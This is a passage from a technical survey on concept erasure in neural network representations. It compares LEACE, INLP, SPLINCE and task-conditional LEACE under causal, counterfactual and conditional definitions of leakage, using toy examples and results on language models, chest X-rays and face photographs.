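Kumar and colleagues' results concern INLP and adversarial removal as they stood in 2022. They conjectured that any other method based on a probe would fail in similar ways. LEACE trains no probe, and He and colleagues note that for a concept with two values it removes at most one direction (after whitening), so it cannot erode the representation as INLP does. But LEACE has the same mixing problem, as does any linear method that achieves linear guardedness.

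In the original example, a weighted sum c₁a + c₂b has a covariance of 0.6c₁ + c₂ with gender, which is zero only if c₂ = −0.6c₁. Every coordinate left by a linear edit that achieves linear guardedness must therefore be a multiple of a − 0.6b, which changes when gender changes. Such an edit cannot also satisfy the causal definition here unless it deletes everything. In a larger representation, an edit could use some other correlate of gender instead of b to cancel the covariance, but linear guardedness does not require this.

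The argument applies however the method finds its edit. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) distinguishes covariance-based erasers, such as LEACE and SPLINCE, from predictive ones, such as INLP and RLACE, which trains a projection against a linear predictor. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed mean projection, which matched 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection and disturbed the rest of the space less. In the example, mean projection deletes the direction (0.6, 1), the difference between the average woman and the average man. This direction is slanted because women are more often nurses.

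*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduced SPLINCE, then called SPLICE, as an extension of LEACE that is meant to protect the task by also keeping the representation's covariance with the task label unchanged. In the example, it does this by scaling up what LEACE leaves, so the first coordinate becomes (a − 0.6b)/0.64. Changing a nurse's gender then shifts that coordinate by 1.875, compared with 1.2 under LEACE, so the erasure is worse by the causal definition.

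How much harm the mixing does depends on what the removal is used for. Kumar and colleagues propose a minimum check, that a removal method should not make a clean classifier use the concept. LEACE fails this check in the example. A classifier that reads only the first coordinate still gets every occupation right, but it becomes more confident about male nurses (1.6) than about female nurses (0.4). Amnesic probing with LEACE would correctly find no loss of accuracy, but its other measure, the change in predicted probabilities, would wrongly suggest that the classifier had used gender.

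Nonlinear probes don't solve this problem either. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses INLP's shrinking vectors by projecting along the gradients of a neural network instead of a linear classifier. The network still learns to use any feature that predicts the concept, including features that are only correlated with it. Methods that aim at full independence can also leave a causal dependence on gender, as the edit a × b does.

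Two remedies try to keep the gender direction from tilting towards a. Ravfogel and colleagues described a refinement of INLP that trains each classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen task class. Among nurses alone, a is constant and cannot help to predict gender, so the classifier has to use b. Kumar and colleagues instead trained their probes on both classes together, with the correlation intact. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates a concept direction and a task direction at the same time and requires them to be perpendicular. In the example, tilting the gender direction towards a would force the occupation direction away from a, which removes the advantage of tilting. Both remedies need labels for the correlated attribute, and the second works only if the model encodes the two attributes in perpendicular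 directions.

### What the definition assumes

The favourable assumptions in the proofs strengthen the case against probes, because a method that fails on neatly separated features is unlikely to do better on mixed ones. But the definition also depends on that separation. Suppose a model stores occupation, a, and gender, b, as u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Changing gender changes both coordinates, so the definition, read literally, requires deleting both, even though occupation is still available as (u + v)/√2. The natural fix is to apply the definition to directions instead of individual coordinates, but the right direction then has to be found, and it may not exist if the model combines the attributes nonlinearly. Elazar and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether language models represent grammatical properties separately, or how anyone would detect it if they did.

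The definition also requires a concept that someone could in principle change. Text length is easy to change by adding ten copies of "pad", which shifts every text's representation by the same amount in the same direction because the Synthetic-Text encoder adds up word vectors. Race in the Twitter data fails this requirement. It is inferred from the words of the tweets and the author's location, and no particular edit to a tweet counts as changing the author's race. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that for most sensitive concepts nobody knows the correct change to the input, so an auditor who adopts their definition will usually have to estimate which features the concept causes.

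Finally, Kumar and colleagues assume for simplicity that the task features are not effects of the concept. Negation in MultiNLI does not fit this assumption well. "Nobody was in the shop" contradicts "A woman was in the shop", but replacing "nobody" with "somebody" removes the contradiction. Changing the concept changes the correct answer to the main task, so a classifier that ignored negation would be wrong about such pairs. The same problem arises for occupation under the direct-influence graph, where a is concept-causal.

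## Measuring concept information after breaking the correlation

Kumar and colleagues' definition requires changing the concept, which is rarely possible for an attribute such as gender. Guerner and colleagues turn the causal view into a measurement that needs only a language model and lists of words. They still measure mutual information, but first break the statistical link between the part of the representation that encodes the concept and the rest.

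### Why the correct subspace looks like a failure

Guerner and colleagues use an orthogonal projection to split each representation H into a concept component, K, and an erased representation, H′, so that H = H′ + K. K lies in a chosen concept subspace, a small set of directions meant to encode the concept. The concept Z is a property of the model's next word, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, so the measurement needs no separately trained probe.

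In their toy language, where "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural, deleting the number coordinate is the right edit, but the lemma (the verb's dictionary form) still reveals the number. The next word is "goes" with probability 0.7 and "walk" with probability 0.3, so the information left in H′ is the entire uncertainty about number:

−0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

Judged by I(Z; H′), the correct deletion is no better than doing nothing.

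### Drawing the two components independently

Guerner and colleagues remove the correlation between lemma and number by defining a counterfactual distribution, q. They take H′ and K from two independently chosen texts, add them, and use the model to predict the next word from the sum. This gives q(h′, k) = p(h′) × p(k), where p is the ordinary distribution.

| Lemma | Number | Probability under p | Probability under q |
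|---|---|---|---|
| go | singular | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| go | plural | 0 | 0.21 |
| walk | singular | 0 | 0.21 |
| walk | plural | 0.3 | 0.09 |

Suppose the model responds to the new combinations as hoped, producing "go" for the second row and "walks" for the third. Then 30% of its verbs are plural for each lemma, and H′ contains no information about number. Counterfactual mutual information, I_q, is mutual information under q. Here I_q(Z; H′) is 0 and I_q(Z; K) is 0.88 bits, so the correct subspace now gets a perfect result.

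The same calculation works for the nurses and surgeons if the next word is a French job title, which shows both occupation and gender: *infirmière* or *infirmier* for a nurse, *chirurgienne* or *chirurgien* for a surgeon. If the model outputs the feminine form whenever b is positive, then a carries 0.28 bits of information about gender under p and none under q.

This result is the same for both causal graphs, because drawing a and b independently breaks their association whether it came from a shared cause or from the influence of gender on occupation. So under the direct-influence graph, a is a feature of gender by Kumar and colleagues' definition but not by the counterfactual measure. The measure depends on how the model uses each component, not on how the attributes are related in the world. A model that ignored b and used the feminine form for every nurse would give the opposite result,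 because a would then carry a full bit about the gender of the next word.

### Four criteria for a concept subspace

Erasure alone is a weak test, because deleting the whole representation passes it. Guerner and colleagues therefore define four conditions, each requiring a quantity to be smaller than some tolerance ε. In these conditions, X is the next word.

- Erasure requires that H′ carry almost no information about the concept: I_q(Z; H′) < ε.
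- Encapsulation requires that K carry almost all the concept information in H: I_q(Z; H) − I_q(Z; K) < ε.
- Containment requires that K reveal almost nothing about the next word beyond the concept: I_q(X; K | Z) < ε.
- Stability requires that H′ keep almost all the other information about the next word: I_q(X; H | Z) − I_q(X; H′ | Z) < ε.

In the toy language, however, a wrong subspace also satisfies all four. Only two vectors occur, one for "goes" and one for "walk". If the concept subspace is the line that joins them, K contains both the lemma and the number, and H′ is the same for every text, so drawing the components independently changes nothing. The number also determines the word, so containment and stability hold trivially. Mixing can only break correlations between the components, and here the lemma and the number are correlated within one component. The criteria can distinguish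 the correct subspace from this one only if the correlation is imperfect.

### The latent-concept graph

To justify the term "counterfactual", Guerner and colleagues propose a causal graph for how a language model produces a word. Ordinarily the text determines H, and the model samples the next word from H. They add a latent variable for the concept, which the text influences but does not fully determine. The text determines H′, the concept determines K, and together H′ and K produce the word. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) also treats concepts as latent variables, but within a causal model of the data.

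In this graph, do(Z=z) removes the arrow from the text to the concept. To compute the effect, one keeps the text's own H′, adds the concept component of another text whose concept value is z, and averages the model's predictions over many such texts.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that all four criteria hold under this intervention for every positive ε. The proof follows almost directly from the assumptions. Removing the arrow makes H′ independent of both Z and K, which gives erasure and encapsulation. K has only one possible value for each value of the concept, so it carries no other information about the word, which gives containment. Stability follows similarly.

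The theorem therefore shows that an ideal concept subspace would meet the criteria. It does not show that any language model has such a subspace, or that a subspace meeting the criteria must have come from such a graph. Real models also depart from the assumptions. They compute H from the text alone, so H cannot encode a concept that the text does not determine. Guerner and colleagues call this a minor departure from reality. The assumption that K has a single value for each concept value looks more demanding, since real vectors vary along any direction.

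### Results for GPT-2 and Llama 2

Guerner and colleagues tested verb number in English, using GPT-2 and Llama 2, and adjective gender in French, using a smaller French GPT-2. They also tested opinions about food, service, noise and ambiance in restaurant reviews by appending a prompt such as "The food was" to a review and comparing the model's probabilities for positive and negative adjectives. For erasure and encapsulation, they considered only words that express the concept, so those two results don't cover the much more common case where the next word has no number, gender or sentiment. For containment and stability, they also included a random sample of 3,000 other words.

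They found each subspace with LEACE and converted each criterion to a score, where 1 is ideal. The erasure score is the share of the original concept information that is missing from H′, and the encapsulation score is the share present in K. The other two scores compare information about the next word in the same way. Correlational erasure is the erasure score computed under the ordinary distribution.

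| | Correlational erasure | Counterfactual erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Number, Llama 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Gender, French GPT-2 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mean, including restaurant aspects | – | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

On average, about a third of the concept information remained in H′, and K alone supplied only half of the original amount. Guerner and colleagues attribute the poor result for French to the model, which is smaller and was trained on less data.

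For number, the correlational and counterfactual scores are close, so breaking the correlation makes little difference. For the restaurant aspects, the correlational score is typically far lower than the counterfactual score (0.27 versus 0.74 in one case). We would expect this if opinions about one aspect usually come with similar opinions about the others. Guerner and colleagues infer that correlated information remains in H′, but that LEACE found the concept's direction more accurately than the correlational score suggests.

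The estimates are sensitive to how they are made. In an earlier version of the paper, LEACE erased only about 50% of the number information in GPT-2 and 30% of the gender information in the French model. The later version also includes verbs and adjectives that the model splits into several pieces. This may or may not explain the change in the estimates, which is much larger than the variation of about 0.04 between runs.

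### A slanted subspace can score well

LEACE finds its subspace from correlations, so it may choose a direction tilted towards a correlate of the concept. Guerner and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible reason for low scores and name two others: the model may encode the concept nonlinearly, or the model and data may be too poor. They cannot tell from the scores which reason applies. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) makes a related argument that probes trained without regularization favour features that are unfaithful under intervention.

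The French job titles are an example of how much a slanted direction affects each score. Suppose the sign of a determines which occupation the next word names, and the sign of b determines the word's gender. The correct edit deletes b, but mean projection deletes the slanted direction (0.6, 1).

| Score | Deleting b | Deleting (0.6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlational erasure | 0.72 | 0 |
| Counterfactual erasure | 1 | 0.99 |
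| Encapsulation | 1 | 0.91 |
| Containment | 1 | 0.77 |
| Stability | 1.39 | 0.60 |

After the slanted deletion, everyone's gender can still be read exactly from H′, as it could after LEACE in the original example. But when a random K is added back, K nearly always determines the sign of b and H′ hardly affects the gender of the next word, so counterfactual erasure is almost perfect. The gap between the two erasure scores can therefore be large even when the direction is about 31 degrees from the correct one, which weakens the inference from the restaurant results. Containment and stability show the slant much more clearly.

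The correct edit has a stability score above 1 because the score divides information under q by information under p. Gender and occupation are correlated under p, so knowing gender leaves only 0.72 bits to learn about occupation, compared with a full bit under q, where the two are independent. Guerner and colleagues expect their scores to lie between 0 and 1, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

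Searching directly for the subspace that minimises I_q(Z; H′) might work better, but Guerner and colleagues did not attempt this because the calculation is intractable. Each candidate subspace defines a new distribution q, and evaluating it requires nested sums over an infinite set of representations. They can estimate scores for a given subspace by sampling, but the best subspace under their criteria remains unknown. Any search would also have to balance those criteria. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (2024) found a trade-off between how completely an intervention changes the target property and how selectively it does so, and no leading method was consistently good at both.

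### Combinations that no text produces

The counterfactual distribution deliberately includes vectors that no text would produce, which make up 42% of the draws in the toy language. The model has never processed "walk" combined with a singular component, so its response to that combination may reveal little about how it handles real text. Guerner and colleagues accept that the two components are probably never independent in practice, but reply that q is meant to provide a measure on which the correct subspace scores best.

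This reply addresses the choice of measure, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's responses to artificial vectors are informative. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often move representations away from the model's natural distribution. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), this divergence is harmless if it lies in directions that later computation ignores, but "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, so that the model behaves as intended through a mechanism it never normally uses. In the pernicious case, I_q could attribute to K information that plays no part in ordinary predictions. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions produce the intended behavior through the model's normal mechanisms.

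The risk is probably smaller for verb number than for the toy language, because most English verbs have both forms. Each concept in the experiments also has only two values, so the subspace is one-dimensional and the edit changes one coordinate to a value it takes in some other text. Grant and colleagues reduce harmful divergence with an added training loss that keeps the altered representations closer to natural ones. But an analyst who kept only the combinations that occur in real text would restore the correlation that q was meant to break.

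### Whether information adds up across the components

Guerner and colleagues prove that the information about Z in H′ and in K adds up to the total in H, I_q(Z; H) = I_q(Z; H′) + I_q(Z; K), but only in the limit where both erasure and encapsulation hold exactly. In that limit, H′ has no information about Z and K has all the information that H does, so the result doesn't show whether the two add up for the imperfect subspaces found in practice.

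Additivity can fail for an exclusive-or concept, such as whether a person's job is typical of their gender, which is true when a and b have the same sign. Under q, the two coordinates are independent, and half of the combinations are typical. Neither coordinate alone gives any information about the concept, but together they determine it. If b is the concept component, the erasure score is a perfect 1 even though the edit has not isolated the concept, as the encapsulation score of 0 shows. The same problem would arise for a grammatical concept such as subject-verb agreement in number.

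If two components are independent, their shares of the information can add up to less than the total but never to more. The measured shares for number added up to 74% of the original information in GPT-2 and 78% in Llama 2. For the restaurant aspects, the totals ranged from 25% to more than 120%. Totals above 100% are possible because the original information is measured under p and the shares under q, although estimation error may also contribute.

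The 25% case had the highest erasure score in the experiment, 0.84, and the lowest encapsulation score, 0.09. Most of the concept information was in neither component alone. It may have depended on their combination, as in the exclusive-or example, or the model may have responded less predictably to the artificial vectors. In either case, the high erasure score is not evidence that LEACE found the concept.

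### What erasure means in causal abstraction theory

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarises a neural network. Geiger and colleagues describe an erasure experiment with a model of three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the concept has been erased. The experimenter specifies in advance what the network should do worse without the concept. For example, erasing "dog" should make its captions inaccurate for pictures that contain dogs. When the switch is on, the simple model produces this degraded behaviour for the relevant inputs, and otherwise it copies the network. The erasure succeeds if the real network behaves as the simple model does.

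No variable in this model represents the concept's values. Geiger and colleagues conclude that erasure can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. On this reading, successfully erasing number would show that the network needs the number component to produce the correct verbs, but not that a plural component makes it produce a plural verb.

Guerner and colleagues reply that their framework shows both, because it measures how predictions change when either component is isolated. The four criteria alone don't support this, because mutual information doesn't depend on which value leads to which output. A model that wrote a singular verb whenever K was plural, and a plural verb whenever K was singular, would get the same encapsulation score as a normal one.

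Their intervention experiment is better evidence. They set the number component to singular or plural and checked which verb form the model made more probable. For both English models, this was the form matching the setting almost as often as it had been the correct form before the intervention. In the earlier GPT-2 experiment, erasure biased the model strongly against plural verbs, yet setting the component to plural made the plural form more probable in about 90% of contexts. The intervention failed in French. Since K held only about half of the number information, Guerner and colleagues conclude that controlling a concept does not require finding its exact direction.

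That conclusion also limits what we can infer about the subspace from successful control. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) similarly argues that erasing one direction can be enough to defeat a linear predictor of a two-valued concept, whether the model's mechanism uses one dimension or eight. The paper instead recommends distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace of a given size whose contents, when swapped between two inputs, flip the model's prediction. This method selects the subspace by its effect on the model rather than by correlation, but each swap can create a vector that no text would produce.

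## The view that only information beyond a permitted variable counts

Guerner and colleagues remove the correlation by combining components of different texts' vectors, which creates vectors that no text would produce. An auditor can instead use only real cases and compare people with the same value of the correlated variable.

This definition permits the recipient of the representation to know a chosen variable W, so whatever W reveals about Z does not count as a leak. Erasure is complete when H′ and Z are independent among people with the same value of W, meaning that the conditional mutual information I(H′; Z | W) is zero. In the two-coordinate example, deleting b meets this standard if W is occupation.

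### Imputation and conditional leakage

He and colleagues call the permitted inference of Z from W "imputation", and any further information about Z in the representation "conditional leakage". Imputation requires only W and some knowledge of the population, not the representation.

One reason to discount information that a permitted variable already provides comes from research on attacks that try to recover a sensitive attribute from a trained model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared four such attacks with guessing the attribute from others correlated with it. On census and hospital records, guessing beat three of the attacks and roughly matched the fourth. An attack that does no better than guessing is poor evidence that the model exposed anything.

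Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, argue that some of this inference is unavoidable. Someone who sends data to a service to have a label computed must let the service learn the label, and therefore anything that can be inferred from it. They call this the task's fundamental leakage and count only what the representation reveals beyond it. They connect this standard to purpose limitation, the data-protection principle that data collected for one purpose should not be used for an incompatible one.

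He and colleagues measure both kinds of inference with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5. Let β be the share of cases with W = 1 among those with the concept, minus the share among those without it. The best AUROC that anyone can achieve from W alone, the imputation ceiling, is

0.5 + |β|/2.

In the example, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, so β = 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8. To check this, suppose we draw a random woman and a random man and use their occupations to guess which is the woman. In 64% of such pairs she is the nurse and he is the surgeon, so the guess is right. In another 32% they have the same occupation, so we have to guess at random and are right half the time. Guessing from occupation therefore scores 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8.

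If H′ reveals nothing about Z beyond W, no attacker can exceed the ceiling, so an AUROC above it proves conditional leakage, but an AUROC below it does not rule leakage out. In the example, LEACE outputs a − 0.6b, and the best ranking of women above men by this number alone has an AUROC of only 0.64. But among nurses every man scores 1.6 and every woman 0.4, and among surgeons every man also scores higher than every woman, so an attacker who knows the occupation can identify everyone's gender with a linear rule.

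The conditional AUROC detects this. It compares positive and negative cases only within the same value of W, then averages the results, weighting each value of W by its number of positive-negative pairs. In the example, LEACE's output has a conditional AUROC of 1. A value of 0.5 does not prove conditional independence, because the attacker may have been too weak, or the average may hide one group in which the attack works.

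### Why global and conditional guardedness conflict

Linear guardedness, LEACE's target, requires zero covariance between H′ and Z across the whole population. The conditional version requires zero covariance within each value of W. He et al. prove that if W and Z are associated, H′ can satisfy both only by losing its linear information about W.

The proof splits the covariance into a part within the values of W and a part between them. Code both attributes as 0 and 1. Let q be the share of cases with W = 1. For each value of W, let c be the covariance between H′ and Z, μ the mean of H′, and ρ the share of cases with Z = 1. Then

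Cov(H′, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

Global guardedness makes the left side zero, and conditional guardedness makes c₀ and c₁ zero, so the last term must also be zero. This happens only if ρ₁ = ρ₀, meaning W and Z are unassociated, or if μ₁ = μ₀, meaning no linear predictor can use H′ to predict W.

In the example, LEACE's output has a mean of 0.64 for nurses and −0.64 for surgeons, so the last term is 0.25 × 1.28 × 0.6 = 0.192. The covariance within each occupation is −0.192, which cancels this term exactly. LEACE offsets the effect of most nurses being women by giving male nurses higher scores than female nurses.

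This cancellation also harms the permitted task. Suppose a score ranks nurses above surgeons with an AUROC of 0.90, equally well among women and among men, and is normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups. He et al. derive what happens if global guardedness shifts the scores of one gender and changes nothing else. With β = 0.6, the AUROC for telling female nurses from male surgeons falls to about 0.70. For male nurses and female surgeons it rises to 0.98, but such pairs are one-sixteenth as common. The overall AUROC drops to about 0.77.

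Akbari and colleagues measured a similar loss of sentiment accuracy for their nonlinear eraser on the skewed tweets. Lowering race accuracy to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5% when race and sentiment were uncorrelated, but from 72.4% to 57.8% at the 80% skew.

### Independence can leave the concept fully exposed

Full independence conflicts with the conditional definition too. He et al. prove that if H′ is independent of Z, and W and Z are associated, any score computed from H′ that carries information about W must also reveal information about Z to someone who knows W.

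When W and Z are unassociated, an H′ that is independent of Z can still carry information about Z once W is known, though it need not. Let W and Z be independent fair coin flips, and let H′ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. H′ is 1 half the time for either value of Z, so it gives no information about Z by itself, and I(H′; Z) is 0. Once W is known, H′ determines Z, so I(H′; Z | W) is one bit.

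*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes an advertiser that shows a software engineering job to men with strong coding skills and to women with weak ones. If half of the women and half of the men have strong skills, the same share of each group sees the advertisement. The decision therefore passes a test of independence between gender and seeing the advertisement, although no woman qualified for the job sees it. Comparing women and men of equal skill reveals the problem.

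### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues respond to the conflict by changing what the eraser removes. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) uses the LEACE formula with a different projection:

h′ = h − S⁺ P_C S (h − E[H]).

Let c₀ and c₁ be the covariances of the original H with Z within each value of W. P_C projects onto their whitened directions, so the edit removes at most two directions when both attributes are binary. Of all linear edits that make both covariances zero, this one changes the representation least. Fitting it requires labels for both attributes, but the fitted edit is the same for everyone, so a hospital can apply it to new patients without knowing their diagnosis.

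In the example, a is constant within each occupation, so only b covaries with gender within an occupation. Deleting b would satisfy the condition with a mean squared change of 1. TC-LEACE satisfies it with a smaller edit. The best linear estimate of b from a is 0.6a, and TC-LEACE subtracts only the remainder, b − 0.6a. The result is (a, 0.6a), with a mean squared change of 0.64.

Since H′ is now just a copy of occupation, an attacker reaches the ceiling of 0.8. Because a classifier that uses only *a* behaves exactly as before, TC-LEACE also passes the check proposed by Kumar and colleagues, which LEACE fails. Like deleting *b*, TC-LEACE fails global linear guardedness.

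The example is unusually favourable because TC-LEACE removes all of the conditional leakage. It guarantees only that women and men have the same mean within each occupation of the sample used to fit it. In a real representation, a nonlinear attacker may still recover much of the gender information within an occupation.

### SPLINCE keeps the global target

SPLINCE, which extends LEACE by keeping the covariance with W unchanged, is also meant to protect the permitted task, but it still requires global guardedness. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves that no other edit meeting both requirements distorts the representation less. Such an edit exists unless the representation's original covariances with the concept and with W point in the same direction.

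By the decomposition above, if W and Z are associated, any globally guarded representation that preserves the task signal must have conditional leakage. In the example, it leaks exactly as much as the LEACE representation.

| Edit | H′ | Linearly guards gender? | I(H′; Z) | I(H′; Z given W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting b | (a, 0) | No | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| LEACE | (a − 0.6b, 0) | Yes | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
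| SPLINCE | (1, 0.6) × (a − 0.6b)/0.64 | Yes | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Product of the coordinates | a × b | Yes | 0 | 0.72 bits |
| TC-LEACE | (a, 0.6a) | No | 0.28 bits | 0 |

For a two-valued concept, SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same direction but arrange what is left differently. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions with either method. SPLINCE can therefore have an advantage only when the classifier stays frozen or its training penalises large weights. The paper reports that SPLINCE outperformed earlier methods on the biographies and on WinoBias, which tests for gender stereotypes in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. On the chest X-rays discussed below, He and colleagues found that SPLINCE differed from LEACE by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers.

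### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested the hospital scenario on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The permitted variable was pneumothorax, present in 3,196 images, and the concept was a chest tube, present in 1,423. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so β was about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling was 0.886. The representations came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. Each attack used either logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever performed better, and was tested on patients whose images had not been used to fit the eraser or the attacker.

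| AUROC | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tubes from H′ alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding tubes within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Finding pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Finding pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE's output passes two common audits. A linear probe does no better than chance on the data used to fit the eraser, which LEACE guarantees, and an attacker who sees only H′ stays below the ceiling. But an attacker who also knows the diagnosis reaches 0.771, far above the 0.578 that He and colleagues set as the limit of what noise could explain. An audit based on the first row would also rank TC-LEACE as worse than LEACE, although the two leak about equally within a diagnosis.

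Erasure harmed the permitted task where the theory predicts it would. On the unedited vectors, the linear classifier distinguished patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube from patients with neither at an AUROC of about 0.95. LEACE lowered this to about 0.61, and TC-LEACE only to about 0.89. For patients with an untreated pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.89 on the unedited vectors, 0.81 after LEACE and 0.85 after TC-LEACE. The higher score on untreated patients suggests that TC-LEACE did not outperform LEACE merely by letting the classifier use tubes as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

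TC-LEACE avoided 76% of LEACE's loss for linear classifiers. The loss was small for a recipient who trains a neural network, at 0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with TC-LEACE. The pattern for linear classifiers was the same on two other encoders, one biomedical and one general, though TC-LEACE leaked slightly more than LEACE on both.

Neither eraser comes close to satisfying the conditional definition, partly because there was too little data. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, which left about 100 for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. To separate this problem from the choice of target, He and colleagues refitted both erasers on the same vectors they would release. A logistic-regression attacker reached 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, both near chance, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The neural network still reached 0.655 after TC-LEACE,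 so much of the remaining leakage is nonlinear. He and colleagues do not offer a nonlinear eraser with a conditional target.

They also tested a method proposed for medical representations, which subtracts from each vector the component predicted by the patient's true attribute. This increased the neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944, probably because the subtraction shifts every patient with a tube by the same amount relative to every patient without one. The shift removes the overall difference between the groups, but most of that difference came from the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the shift therefore creates a new difference that reveals the tube.

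### Faces and weaker associations

The hospital data provide only one pair of attributes, which are very strongly associated. He and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They used four general-purpose image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, with |β| ranging from 0 to 0.684.

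After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 depending on the encoder, and between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage above chance remained, even though most pairs were weakly associated. Much of this is the well-known gap between linear and nonlinear attackers. A logistic-regression attacker who knew W reached an AUROC of only 0.579 for the CLIP encoder, rising to 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of pairs.

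The choice between global and conditional erasure made much less difference here. Averaged over all pairs, the AUROC of an attacker who saw only H′ differed from the conditional AUROC by about 0.003. The loss from comparing cases with different values of the concept fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007 with TC-LEACE, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It was concentrated in the most strongly associated third of pairs, where TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. For the least associated third, TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can delete two directions instead of one.

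The formula from He and colleagues also predicted the damage LEACE would cause, using only the unedited vectors, with an average error of about 0.003. A data owner can therefore easily check whether the choice of target matters for a particular pair. It hardly matters for most CelebA pairs, and the evidence that it matters a great deal in practice comes mainly from the X-rays.

### Who decides what is permitted

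This definition depends on W, and measurement cannot determine what W should be. In employment, the law partly determines it. Dutta and colleagues point to the US Equal Pay Act, which accepts pay differences explained by merit or seniority, and to the business necessity defence, which allows requirements that a job needs even if they disadvantage a group. An employer cannot simply declare a requirement necessary. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court rejected aptitude tests because they were not related to the job. Dutta and colleagues take the list of exempt features as given, and acknowledge that compiling it may require domain knowledge and ethical judgement.

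A person can consent to share W without knowing what else it reveals about them. Stadler and colleagues examined photographs of faces in which the label "attractive" had a correlation of −0.31 with "male". A person who agrees to have a service rate their attractiveness also gives it some evidence of their gender, probably without expecting to. To obtain informed consent, the service would have to list every attribute the label might reveal, which Stadler and colleagues consider infeasible. They warn that even a representation that reveals nothing beyond the label can enable discrimination or violate people's expectations about how their information flows.

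What counts as leakage also depends on how finely W is defined. After De-Arteaga and colleagues balanced women and men within each occupation, their classifiers could still identify gender in about two thirds of biographies. Under this definition, all of the accuracy above chance is leakage. But some of it may come from specialties within an occupation. If a larger share of female surgeons than male surgeons are paediatric surgeons, the gender information in that specialty is leakage when W records only "surgeon", but not when it records the exact kind of surgeon.

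Permitting more information can increase the measured leak. The product a × b, for example, leaks nothing when no information is permitted but 0.72 bits when occupation is permitted. Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a measure of unexcused disparity should have, including that it never increases as more features are exempted. Conditional mutual information lacks this property, and they prove that no measure computed from observed data alone can have all six.

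The definition can also protect only a limited number of concepts at once. Stadler and colleagues require a representation to reveal nothing but the label, whatever the attacker wants to know. They assume that every input has a nonzero probability of carrying any given label, which is plausible for subjective labels such as "smiling". Under that assumption, if a representation improves the accuracy of predicting the label by some factor over guessing, it also improves the accuracy of predicting some other attribute by at least as large a factor, even for an attacker who already knows the label. This is because predicting an uncertain label requires details of the input that the label itself doesn't determine.

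The theorem allows that attribute to be any function of the input, even one nobody cares about. But in experiments on 12 facial attributes, Stadler et al. found a named attribute that leaked this much for every task. When they trained a model to hide the worst one, another took its place. He et al. avoid the theorem by protecting only one attribute, so their guarantee doesn't cover a patient's age or race.

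### Conditioning is not an intervention

Conditioning on W selects the cases that already have a given value instead of setting W to that value. The conditional definition therefore differs from the causal one, although "holding occupation fixed" sounds like setting it to a value. Selecting cases can also create associations, as it did for the mechanic's batteries and starters.

Dutta and colleagues give an example with a biased test. Suppose ability is 0 or 1 with equal probability and unrelated to gender, and a coding test reports ability plus one point for men. The test score is the permitted variable. A model with enough other information to recover ability hires on that alone. Its decisions are independent of gender and wouldn't change if a candidate's gender did.

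Half the candidates score 1 on the test. Among them, the women have ability 1 and the men have ability 0, so the model hires all of the women and none of the men. The conditional mutual information between gender and the decision, given the test score, is 0.5 bits. An auditor who used this definition would report a leak in the fairest model available, and an eraser that enforced conditional independence would have to remove information about ability for these candidates. The test score is a bad choice of W because it is an effect of both gender and ability, but the auditor would have to know how the score arises to discover this.

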